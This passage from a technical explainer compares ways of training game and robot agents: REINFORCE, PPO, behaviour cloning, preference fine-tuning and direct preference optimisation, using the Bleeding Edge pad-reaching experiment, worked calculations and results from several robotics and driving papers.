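where the clip function holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, suppose the agent had given a good action a probability of 10%. Once training has raised it to 12%, the ratio is 1.2 and the objective offers nothing for raising it further on the same data.

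These additions make PPO more stable but harder to run and tune. For a language model, PPO can require four large models in memory at once: the policy, the earlier policy for the KL penalty, the reward model and the value network.

Ahmadian and colleagues argued that training language models doesn't require all of PPO's components. Because the reward model scores only the finished response, they treated the whole response as one action. PPO earned higher reward the less it relied on its value estimates, and the best version used the full reward of each response. Removing the clipping made little difference, since on average it affected less than 5% of a batch. In their main comparison, a plain REINFORCE-style method beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across two datasets and several base models. They attributed this to pre-training and fine-tuning, which leave a language model with most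 of its probability on a few plausible next words, so wild updates are rare.

Jelley and colleagues applied the same argument to their agent, which also gets one score at the end of a rollout. Fine-tuning brings the agent close to the behaviour they want before reinforcement learning begins.

The argument is weaker for agents than for text, though. Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that value estimates are useful in a highly random environment, and a game that reacts to every action is closer to that than text generation is.

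Later evidence from robots is mixed. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) compared methods on vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on pre-trained image-and-text models. PPO consistently beat group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no value network and scores each attempt against the average of a group. The paper suggests this is because every action changes the robot's surroundings, which makes GRPO's estimates unreliable. But *TGRPO* (2025) reports better results than PPO on robot policies using a version of GRPO that compares whole trajectories as well as single steps.

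None of this compares plain REINFORCE with PPO on an agent, and Jelley's team did not run PPO. Their results show that REINFORCE was good enough for a ten-second task with a well-prepared agent. On longer tasks, where one score covers thousands of actions, a value estimate may well be worth adding.

### The left pad worked and the right pad stalled

The team began with the left pad and tried reward models trained on anything from 100 to 500,000 comparisons. All of them could train an agent to go left consistently, though the more accurate ones generally gave better results. This is the study's strongest evidence for learning a reward from comparisons, because even labels that a person could have supplied in under an hour gave the agent a preference that behaviour cloning on the balanced examples could not. Training was slow, and the agent needed most of the 600 updates to learn this.

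After the same day of training, the agent reached the right pad in only about 40% of episodes, even though that pad should have been just as easy.

To find out why, the team checked where the fine-tuned agent's successful rollouts had started. Those that reached the left pad came fairly evenly from all four starting points. Of those that reached the right pad, only 1% came from the starting points on the right side of the island, and 84% came from a single point at the bottom left. The agent starts on the right in half its episodes and almost never reaches the right pad from there, so those episodes provide almost no success to reinforce.

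A rough calculation shows how rare those successes were. If 30% of all the fine-tuned agent's rollouts reached the right pad, it succeeded in about 59% of attempts from the left and about 0.6% from the right. A batch of 16 episodes contains about eight starts on the right, so at first the agent would reach the right pad from there about once every 20 batches.

The push formula is consistent with this. If the agent picks the preferred pad with probability 0.01 instead of one third, and the rewards are still 0.9 and 0.4, the push towards that pad falls from 0.11 to 0.005. The push shrinks because the agent rarely tries the pad, even though its reward is unchanged. An agent that mastered only the left-hand starting points would succeed in 50% of episodes, so a result near 40% roughly fits this explanation.

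Jelley and colleagues blame the fine-tuning stage, which made the agent's runs more direct and more successful but less varied. The 300 examples were balanced by pad, but there may have been too few to cover every starting point for each pad. If most of the 100 runs to the right pad started on the left, the agent would have had little to imitate from the other side.

The team tested its explanation by skipping fine-tuning and running reinforcement learning on the base agent with the same reward models. The base agent learned to go left and right more evenly, which supports the explanation that fine-tuning had caused the imbalance. But it ended with a lower success rate than the fine-tuned agent. It had also started with a much lower one, and the reward models were trained only on the fine-tuned agent's tidier rollouts. Fine-tuning was therefore worthwhile overall, even though it made one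 of the two goals harder to learn.

Starting habits also affected the smaller networks. When the team applied reinforcement learning to agents trained from scratch on the 300 runs, larger networks generally improved faster. The 25-million-parameter network was a partial exception because it already tended to go to the right.

*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) shows that the problem extends beyond one island. It proves that behaviour cloning can imitate as well as its data allow and still leave out actions that the demonstrator sometimes takes. In the case it constructs, this happens for about half of the possible datasets from the demonstrator. The cloned policy then never tries some of the actions that lead to the best results, so reinforcement learning from its own rollouts can't discover them. Making the policy occasionally try every action fixes this, but trying unlikely actions more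 often makes it perform worse, and trying them less often means it needs more rollouts. The *Bleeding Edge* agent had a milder version of the problem, since it did occasionally go right from the right-hand side. With unlimited game time it might have learned to do so reliably, but the team had allowed only a day.

### Imitating the best rollouts first

To solve this, the team added preference fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. In this stage, the agent imitated the 20% of training rollouts that the reward model scored highest. That is 200 of the full 1,000 rollouts, or three of the roughly 15 used to make 100 comparisons. The stage trains the same small part of the network as reinforcement learning and takes less than an hour on four GPUs. It reuses existing rollouts, so it needs no new game time.

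The idea comes from Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), a 2023 method in which a language model repeatedly generates answers and is trained to imitate the good ones. Jelley and colleagues ran only one round and suggest that more rounds could save further game time.

For the left pad, preference fine-tuning improved later training with every reward model the team tried. For the right pad, the agent stalled without preference fine-tuning but succeeded with it on the same budget. Jelley and colleagues explain that preference fine-tuning makes the preferred behaviour more common before reinforcement learning begins, so the agent has more successes to learn from.

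That explanation is incomplete. If about 300 of the 1,000 training rollouts reached the right pad and only 1% of those started on the right, then at most a few of the 200 best rollouts started there. The agent had almost nothing to copy for the starting points where it was failing. It must have applied something it learned from the other side, which is plausible because the four starting points are close together and the right pad looks similar from all of them. If the agent became more likely to turn towards that pad, it could have succeeded a few more times from the right-hand side, and REINFORCE could then build on those successes. The same fix might not work on a larger map, where the starting points have little in common.

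With preference fine-tuning and the reward models trained on 500,000 comparisons, the final agents reached the chosen pad, left or right, in nearly 100% of episodes. The project's web page has videos of this. Practice in the live game also fixed the failures that remained after imitation.

Jelley and colleagues directly tested pre-training, fine-tuning, the design of the reward model and preference fine-tuning, and the results support parts of their claim that no single stage would have been enough. They did not train an agent on the coded rule itself, which would have shown whether using the learned reward reduced speed or reliability. They also did not fine-tune an agent on the 100 left-pad examples alone, which is the easiest way to get an agent that goes left.

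## The case for imitation alone

The *Bleeding Edge* agent could usually reach a pad after imitation alone. Advocates of imitation would improve on that with more or better demonstrations and skip the later stages. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the usual reasons. For many tasks, showing the desired behaviour is easier than writing a reward for it. An agent that copies also doesn't need to explore, so it learns from less data and its training is more stable. It can learn from recordings, without a live game, and there is no reward model whose errors it could exploit. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020) describes a contest entry whose team chose behaviour cloning because reinforcement learning seemed too unreliable for the contest's evaluation. The team came fifth of the ten finalists, from a field of 40.

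### How far large-scale imitation goes

*Lumine* (2025), from ByteDance, reports the longest tasks that an agent has completed through imitation. The team took a vision-language model, already trained on images and text, and trained it on the open-world game *Genshin Impact* in three rounds of imitation. These used 1,731 hours of ordinary play, 200 hours of play with instructions, and 15 hours with written reasoning. The agent succeeded in over 80% of short instructed tasks and finished a storyline that takes people about five hours. The pre-training recordings included that storyline, so memory may have helped. But the agent also finished a five-hour chapter of *Honkai: Star Rail*, a game it hadn't been trained on.

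Demonstrations from other games can also help a designer who lacks a large archive. *Game-TARS* (2025), also from ByteDance, describes an agent trained on more than 500 billion tokens (the small units into which such a model divides text and images), including over 20,000 hours of play. The agent's success rate on Minecraft tasks rose from 42% to 65% when the team added 200 billion tokens from other games, and to 72% when it added image-and-text data and recordings of other computer work.

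Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, measured this kind of transfer more directly. They pre-trained a network on their whole collection except one game, fine-tuned it on that game, and compared it with an identical network trained from scratch on the same data from that game. On a 3D role-playing game with 30 hours of recordings, pre-training raised task completion by 52% for combat, 25% for navigation and 5% for tasks peculiar to that game. These gains are relative, so 52% would raise a completion rate of 40% to about 61%. The average gain over different amounts of data was 25% for this game and 10% for a game whose style was rarer in the collection. Magne and colleagues don't claim that imitation is enough. Their agent reacts to a single image and can't plan or follow instructions, and they suggest adding language training and reinforcement learning later.

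Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, paid experienced players' recordings the closest attention. Their Pixels2Play (P2P) models learned from over 8,300 hours of play with recorded keyboard and mouse inputs. To see what more data buys, the team trained its largest model on between 6% and 100% of a 7,000-hour subset of $D$ images and fitted the curve

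$$L(D) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.234}$$

where $L$ is the prediction error on unseen recordings and $L_\infty$ is the part that no amount of data would remove. Each doubling of the data cuts the removable part by about 15%, so halving it takes roughly 19 times as much data.

In *Cortex*, Malyshau (2026) trained a compact agent on the 475 hours of *Quake* in P2P's public data. The agent got past the opening gate in all 40 of its two-minute attempts at the first level and killed at least one enemy in 38, but it never finished the level. The smallest P2P model and NitroGen also failed to finish it in all five of their attempts, and usually got less far. Five attempts are too few to rank the models, and NitroGen had to play through an improvised conversion from gamepad to keyboard.

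| Agent | Hours of play | Games | Network size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumine | about 1,950 | 1 | 7 billion |
| Game-TARS | over 20,000, plus other data | over 500 | 2.5 billion active in the smaller version |
| NitroGen | 40,000 | over 1,000 | about 500 million |
| P2P | over 8,300 | over 40 | 150 million to 1.2 billion |
| Cortex | 475 | 1 | 11 million trained, 29 million frozen |

### Recovering actions from video

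The internet has far more gameplay video than anyone could record for training, but most of it doesn't include the player's inputs. One solution is an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the action at each moment from the images before and after it:

$$\tilde a_t \sim p(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t, \dots, o_T)$$

An inverse dynamics model infers each action from the observations before and after it. If the view swings left in the next image, the player probably moved the mouse left. A policy has a harder task because it gets no observations after $o_t$. Researchers train the inverse dynamics model on recordings with known inputs, use it to label other videos, and then train the policy on those labels. In 2022, the VPT project labelled 70,000 hours of Minecraft video this way.

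Yue and colleagues inferred players' actions from about ten times as much video as they had with recorded actions. They pre-trained a model on the inferred actions and fine-tuned it on the recorded ones. It predicted players' actions much better than a model of the same size trained on recordings alone, but evaluators didn't significantly prefer its play. In two simple test games, its average lap time improved from 44 to 38 seconds, but its shooting score fell from 28 to 24. The team suspects that training on unrelated videos gave it movements that didn't suit the test games.

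NitroGen's developers found videos that display the inputs. Some players add a picture of a controller to the corner of the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. The team collected 71,000 hours of such video and processed it in three steps:

1. Software compared 25 images from each video with about 300 controller pictures to find the controller on the screen.
2. A network read the buttons and joystick positions. It had learned from 8 million artificial examples, which the team made by drawing controllers with random settings over game images.
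3. The team kept only stretches in which the player did something in at least half of the steps. Without this filter, the agent did nothing too often. About 55% of the video remained, or 40,000 hours.

Tested against recorded inputs, the network identified 96% of button states correctly, and its estimates explained 84% of the variation in joystick position. The team hid the controller picture while training the agent, which could otherwise have learned to read the inputs from the screen.

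### How small errors accumulate

If an imitator slips, it may land in a situation that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to slip again. Suppose it picks a wrong action with average probability $\varepsilon$ in the demonstrator's situations, and an attempt lasts $T$ steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound

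$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of an attempt, $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy and each step costs between 0 and 1. If every mistake costs 1, $T^2\varepsilon$ limits the expected number of extra mistakes.

For a run of 100 steps, like the ten-second run to a pad, and an error rate of 0.001, the limit is $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$ expected mistakes. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number would be $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$. In the worst case, the agent has a 10% chance of a mistake on the first step and no chance of a later one while it stays on the demonstrator's path, which still averages 0.001 over 100 steps. If that first mistake ruins all 100 steps, the expected number of mistakes is 10% of 100, or 10.

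Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, collects demonstrations in the situations that the agent itself reaches. The current agent plays, an expert supplies the right action for each situation that comes up, and the agent retrains on all the data collected so far. After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about $uT\varepsilon$ plus a constant, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With $u = 1$, the main term is 0.1, as in the example. If one wrong step sends the character over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. The error rate $\varepsilon$ also covers the agent's own situations, which are more varied than the demonstrator's, so keeping it at 0.001 may be harder.

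P2P's developers used a simpler version. A person watched the agent play, took over when it got stuck, steered it back to a normal situation and returned control. Only the person's actions counted in the training loss. These corrections made up less than 1% of the data with recorded inputs, so the method can require little human effort, although the team didn't measure their separate effect.

Malyshau proposes the same remedy for Cortex, which died in 33 of its 40 attempts and often got stuck facing a wall or water. Those failures are consistent with accumulating error. But Malyshau also noticed that players in similar positions turned different ways, so conflicting demonstrations may have caused some of the failures. Corrections would help with both problems, but they require a live game and a person to watch it, so imitation would lose one of its advantages.

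### When the growth disappears and when it returns

The quadratic bound describes the worst case. Lumine's five-hour storyline takes about 90,000 steps at five observations a second. With an error rate of 0.001, the bound would allow about 8 million mistakes, far more than there are steps, so it is uninformative for such a task.

Foster and colleagues found a better bound for behaviour cloning with the usual loss, $-\log \pi(a_t \mid \dots)$. Added up over a demonstration, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the agent would make every one of the demonstrator's choices. Keeping it low therefore limits the chance of a slip anywhere in the attempt, whereas the older argument limits the chance at each step and then adds these up. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, the shortfall in reward is at most on the order of

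$$R\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from and $R$ is the largest possible total reward. The length of the task doesn't appear. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then $R = T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$, so doubling the length doubles the bound rather than quadrupling it. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, agents trained on a given number of demonstrations did no worse on longer tasks.

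The result assumes that the same network chooses the action at every step, which is normal practice, and that it can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues show that DAgger-style corrections can't improve the worst case, though they expect corrections to help in practice. For demonstrators who act partly at random, quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are easy to recover from. To an imitator, a large group of players who choose different pads from the same position is equivalent to one demonstrator who acts partly at random.

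Continuous actions bring a worse problem. An agent can copy a button press exactly, but it will always get the angle of a robot's joint slightly wrong. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that the resulting error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. An error that grows by 10% a step is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die away by themselves, because the imitator's reactions can amplify them. In a simulation built to show the effect, every learned policy eventually did worse than doing nothing.

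The proof for stable systems covers only policies that respond smoothly to the current situation, with at most a fixed amount of random noise. Many robot policies instead predict a short sequence, or chunk, of actions and carry it out without using new observations. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially in stable systems, since the agent can't react to its own small errors within a chunk. In unstable systems, no method that learns only from ordinary expert demonstrations can prevent this growth. Zhang and colleagues show that adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording can prevent it, because the data then include recoveries from small disturbances. Unlike DAgger, this doesn't require the expert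 to return for repeated rounds.

The *Bleeding Edge* agent and P2P choose from fixed sets of joystick or mouse values, so the more favourable theory fits them more closely. NitroGen produces continuous joystick positions, but it predicts 16 actions at a time.

### Good predictions without good play

Doing without a reward model doesn't rule out shortcuts. In *Game-TARS*'s data, over 90% of actions repeat the one before, so an agent can predict most of them by copying its last action and ignoring the screen. The team reduced the weight of repeated actions in the loss:

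$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \gamma^{\,k_t - 1} \log \pi(a_t \mid \dots), \qquad \gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $k_t$ counts how many steps in a row the action has stayed the same. If a player holds a key for four steps, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. With this change, prediction accuracy on steps where the action changed rose from 12% to 39%, and success on Minecraft combat tasks rose from 15% to 22%, even though overall prediction accuracy fell from 59% to 47%.

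Yue and colleagues think scale may solve much of this problem. They replaced some of the images in a recording with images from other scenes in the same game, kept the record of past actions the same, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Larger models and models trained on more data generally depended more on the images. That is encouraging, but a model that depends on the images can still make the wrong prediction from them.

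Training Cortex for longer and letting it see more of the past both improved its predictions on unseen recordings without consistently improving its play. Developers who rely on imitation therefore still need to measure success in the live game to choose between versions of an agent, even if they never use that measure for training.

### Choosing which behaviour to copy

Agents trained by imitation also copy the unwanted behaviour in their data, such as the detours that probably helped keep the *Bleeding Edge* base agent's success rate down to 56%. Advocates of imitation can reply that developers should filter the recordings, or label them so that an instruction elicits the wanted behaviour.

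The filters in these projects mostly remove faulty or idle recordings. P2P's developers, for example, flagged any recording in which one key was held down for more than 60% of the time, and had people review it. To choose between two competent styles of play, someone has to judge the recordings, which is much the same work as judging rollouts, though a coded rule can do it easily when the goal is to reach a particular pad. Filtering also discards data. If one recording in a hundred showed the wanted style, the 9,875 hours of *Bleeding Edge* would shrink to about 99.

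Selecting for one quality can affect others. Malyshau trained a version of Cortex on more of the moments that resembled its failures. Deaths fell from 15 to 10 in 20 attempts, but attempts with a kill also fell from 19 to 16, and the agent no longer always got past the first gate.

Conditioning on instructions keeps all the data. The network receives an instruction $I$ with each recording and learns $\pi(a_t \mid I, o_t, \dots)$. Suppose each of the 300 runs used to fine-tune the *Bleeding Edge* agent were labelled with the name of its pad. The name would determine the choice of pad, so the loss on that choice could fall from 1.10 to zero. The agent could then use all 300 examples to learn to run to a pad, and could go left on request. Bignell and colleagues' route-following agents suggest that this would work, although they received part of the target recording instead of a name.

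Yue and colleagues tested the written instruction "press the red button" in a *Quake* maze where the player must press three red buttons to open a door. Without the instruction, their models never pressed all three. Adding it raised the success rate substantially, although each model had only five attempts with the text and five without. But after pre-training, Game-TARS tended to press common keys regardless of the instructions. During later training, its developers randomly changed which key did what and described the new controls in the prompt, so that the agent had to read them.

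An instruction can select only behaviour that the labels describe. P2P's labels came from a commercial vision-language model, which processed the recordings afterwards and inferred what the player might have been told to do. Such models often process only about one image a second, so the team asked for goals such as "move toward the skull gate" rather than momentary commands. These labels describe where a player was going but say little about how they played. To get an agent that plays like a cautious veteran, someone would have to label caution consistently across the recordings.

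An agent trained on good demonstrations may also fail to match them, as the fine-tuned *Bleeding Edge* agent still sometimes did. More demonstrations or corrections might have removed those failures, but Jelley and colleagues tested only reinforcement learning as a remedy. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, another agent for 3D games, also learns from its own experience after imitating people.

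## The case for training directly on the comparisons

Preference pairs let developers use failed attempts, which they leave out of imitation data because an imitator can't learn from them. Each pair has a label marking one attempt as worse than the other. Some researchers therefore keep the comparisons but drop the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning that follows it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to do this in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, DPO, trains the policy directly with a loss computed from the preference pairs.

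The case for training directly on the comparisons is mostly practical. Rafailov and colleagues call reinforcement learning from human feedback complex and often unstable. DPO needs only the policy, a frozen copy of it and a fixed set of pairs. It would have replaced the reward model and the 9,600 live episodes in *Bleeding Edge*. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) add in *Contrastive Preference Learning* that it is difficult to determine which actions earned the reward when using reinforcement learning on long tasks.

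### From a reward to a loss on the policy

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ a response and $r(x,y)$ its reward. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

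Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually the fine-tuned model, and $\beta$ sets the cost of moving away from it. For any reward, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This policy multiplies the old probability of each response by a factor that grows with the response's reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. No policy can do better, because the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL term is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise.

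Suppose the reference agent picks each of the three pads a third of the time, and the left pad has a reward of 1 and the others 0. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy picks the left pad 58% of the time. With $\beta = 0.25$, the penalty for departing from the reference is smaller, and the best policy picks the left pad 96% of the time.

With three options, $Z(x)$ is easy to calculate. Nobody can add up the terms for every possible text, or for every possible run across the island. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the formula for the reward:

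$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both and disappears in the subtraction. With the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, each response gets a score

$$u_\theta(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

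and the usual loss for fitting preferences becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(u_\theta(y_w) - u_\theta(y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other one. This is the reward model's loss from earlier, except that the score is now $\beta$ times the log of how much more likely the policy has made the response.

### One pair in numbers

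This example uses two runs across the island, with $\beta = 0.1$ and made-up log-probabilities. The log-probabilities are large negative numbers because each is a sum over about a hundred steps.

| Policy | Log-probability of preferred run | Log-probability of other run | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −120 | −118 | 0.69 |
| Policy A | −117 | −121 | 0.44 |
| Policy B | −130 | −134 | 0.44 |

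Policy A has raised the log-probability of the preferred run by 3 and lowered that of the other by 3. The difference is 6, which becomes 0.6 when multiplied by $\beta$, so the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.6)$, or about 0.44. The reference policy found the other run more likely, but this doesn't affect the loss, which depends only on changes from the reference.

The loss pushes the log-probability of the preferred run up and that of the other run down, but it depends only on the gap between them, so both can end up lower. Each push is scaled by a weight that is larger when the policy ranks the pair worse. This weight is 0.50 at the start and 0.35 at policy A. Rafailov and colleagues found that a language model could degenerate without this weighting.

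Policy B has the same loss as policy A, even though it makes the preferred run about 22,000 times less likely than the reference does, because it reduces the other run's probability by a larger factor. The lost probability has gone to runs outside the pair, and the label contains no information about those runs.

### From one response to a whole trajectory

For an agent, the starting state replaces the prompt and a trajectory replaces the response. As with REINFORCE, the starting-state probability $\mu$ and the environment's reactions $g$ drop out, because training changes only the policy:

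$$\frac{\Pr_\theta(\tau)}{\Pr_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} = \frac{\mu(s_0) \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, g(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}{\mu(s_0) \prod_t \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\, g(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)} = \prod_t \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The logarithm turns this product into a sum over steps, so the loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{t \in \tau_w} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - \beta \sum_{t \in \tau_l} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\right)$$

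A developer can calculate all of this from recordings, without running the game.

### When luck decides the comparison

The cancellation is correct, but the formula for the best policy assumes that training can give any response any probability. This is true of a language model's answers, but an agent controls only its own actions, and training can't change how the game responds to them.

Suppose a character can take a safe path, with a reward of 1, or a rickety bridge, which holds 80% of the time for a reward of 2 and collapses 20% of the time for a reward of −5. The path is the better choice, because the bridge's average reward is 0.6. If people compare bridge attempts with path attempts according to the Bradley–Terry model, they prefer a successful crossing to the path 73% of the time and a collapse almost never, so they prefer the bridge in about 59% of all comparisons. DPO therefore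 makes the bridge more likely, because its loss depends only on actions, and successful and failed crossings contain the same action. A reward model that scores the outcomes could learn how bad a collapse is, and reinforcement learning would then average over successes and collapses and choose the path.

The size of the error has an exact form. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most that an agent can expect to earn from state $s$ onwards, after subtracting KL penalties. For the best policy, the rewards along a trajectory add up to

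$$\sum_t r_t = V^*(s_0) + \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \sum_t \Big(V^*(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\big]\Big)$$

The last sum measures luck, which is how much better each new state turned out than the average for that action. It is +1.4 when the bridge holds and −5.6 when it collapses. *2D-DPO* (2024) derives the equation without this sum for text, where each word the model picks has only one possible result. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) finds a similar leftover term for language models that receive messages from outside, and concludes that the DPO loss is valid only if those messages are predictable from what came before. A ten-second run to a pad probably involves little luck, but a full match with seven other players involves a lot.

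One remedy is to judge the decisions instead of the results. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people prefer the trajectory with less regret:

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

In this formula, $V^*$ leaves out KL penalties, and $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the most reward the agent can expect after taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Because $Q^*$ averages over everything the environment might do next, taking the bridge has a regret of 0.4 whether or not the bridge holds.

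Hejna and colleagues turned this into a direct training method that remains valid in random environments. They use reinforcement learning theory in which the agent gets a bonus for acting unpredictably. There, $Q^* - V^*$ for an action is proportional to its log-probability under the best policy, so the method can again use the policy in place of the missing quantity. The method works only if the labels reflect the quality of decisions. A person would have to judge the bridge as a gamble even after watching it hold, and a label that records only success or failure can't reflect that judgment.

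### Why both attempts should start in the same place

The term $V^*(s_0)$, the value of the starting position, cancels within a pair only if both attempts start in the same state. Otherwise people may prefer an attempt because it began beside the pad, and the loss will attribute that advantage to its actions.

*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) raises the related objection that the normalising term depends on the current state, and two attempts soon reach different states. This objection does not hold in a deterministic environment, because the equation above adds and subtracts the value of each intermediate state once, leaving only the value of the starting state.

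The *Bleeding Edge* agent started from four different points, and the coded rule compared its 1,000 rollouts regardless of where they began. About 125,000 of the 499,500 pairs, roughly a quarter, would share a starting point, and DPO should use only those. A reward model can use all the pairs because it scores every rollout on the same scale.

### Robots: whole attempts and single stages

*GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applied the trajectory loss to OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters. In each round, the robot attempted tasks many times, and the team paired the best attempts with the worst. They ranked the attempts automatically, using a score that combined task success, the probability that the policy itself gave to the attempt, and penalty formulas that a language model had written for each stage of the task. Across 30 real-world tasks, the average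 success rate was 32% after imitation, 39% with DPO on single steps, and 50% with GRAPE. When the penalty formulas stressed safety, the real-world collision rate fell from 53% to 30%. The method needs no trained reward model, but it still needs new rollouts in every round.

A single label for a whole attempt has the same drawback as the single score in REINFORCE. If a robot reaches for a block, grasps it and then drops it, training makes the good reach less likely along with the drop. *STARE-VLA* (Xu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits each attempt into stages, such as reach, grasp, transport and place, using coded rules about the positions of the gripper and the object. It compares attempts stage by stage, and only where the previous stage succeeded. The preferences come from success and failure, again without people.

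Their score for a stage is the average log-ratio per step minus a penalty, such as the gripper's average distance from the object as it reaches. The team meant the penalty to favour neater movements, but recorded distances don't change during training, so it can only change how much each pair counts. As the formula stands, a pair in which the preferred attempt was much neater counts for less, because its loss is already low.

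The team tested OpenVLA and a newer model, π0.5, on two simulated benchmarks. Each figure is the average success rate over four tasks, with 300 attempts per task.

| Model and benchmark | Imitation only | Comparing whole attempts | Comparing stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, SimplerEnv | 41.7% | 43.9% | 51.6% |
| OpenVLA, ManiSkill3 | 15.0% | 18.0% | 20.8% |
| π0.5, SimplerEnv | 57.1% | 53.6% | 60.5% |
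| π0.5, ManiSkill3 | 25.6% | 22.6% | 27.7% |

π0.5 performed worse after training on comparisons of whole attempts with GRAPE's method than it did after imitation. Comparing stages improved results in every row of the results table, but gains of two or three points could be due to chance. The clearest improvement was in OpenVLA's success rate at stacking one block on another, which rose from 21% to 44%. The paper's headline result of 98% on SimplerEnv came from a longer pipeline that adds PPO in the simulator.

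When attempts are split into stages, they also rarely start each stage from exactly the same state. Two robots that have both grasped a block, for example, usually hold it in slightly different positions, so the starting values cancel only approximately.

### Driving: one choice out of twelve

Comparing planned trajectories for a car avoids both problems. *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) used a model that predicts where a car should go over the next five seconds. For each scene, the model produced 12 possible trajectories. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model from Google, received camera images, the car's speed and route, and a top-down picture of each trajectory, and picked the best trajectory. Pairing its choice with each of the other 11 gave 11 preference pairs. The pairs all share a starting state, and luck doesn't affect the comparisons because nobody drives the trajectories.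 For the same reason, the experiment can't show how the trained model would perform in traffic that reacts to it.

The team had 2,037 scenes for training and 479 for testing. In each scene, human raters had scored three trajectories from 0 to 10. The test measured how well the model's output matched the trajectories the raters liked.

| Training after pre-training | Rater score | Average distance from the top-rated trajectory |
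|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| DPO on Gemini's choices | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation of the top-rated trajectory | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation and DPO on human preferences | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation and DPO on Gemini's choices | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

DPO worked poorly as a replacement for imitating good examples but helped when added to it. Training on Gemini's choices produced a higher rater score than training on human preferences. The team attributes this partly to quantity, since the human data gave at most three pairs per scene. Gemini's picks scored 7.30, only slightly above the 7.23 for the trajectories that the driving model rated most likely.

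Some preference pairs are made without anyone judging them. In *Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026) drew a robot's upcoming motion onto its camera image. They treated the recorded movement as preferred and a movement from an unrelated example as rejected. Training on these pairs, together with further imitation, raised OpenVLA's average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, by 3.15%. Here DPO makes the robot's actions depend more on the image, a goal that has little to do with what people want.

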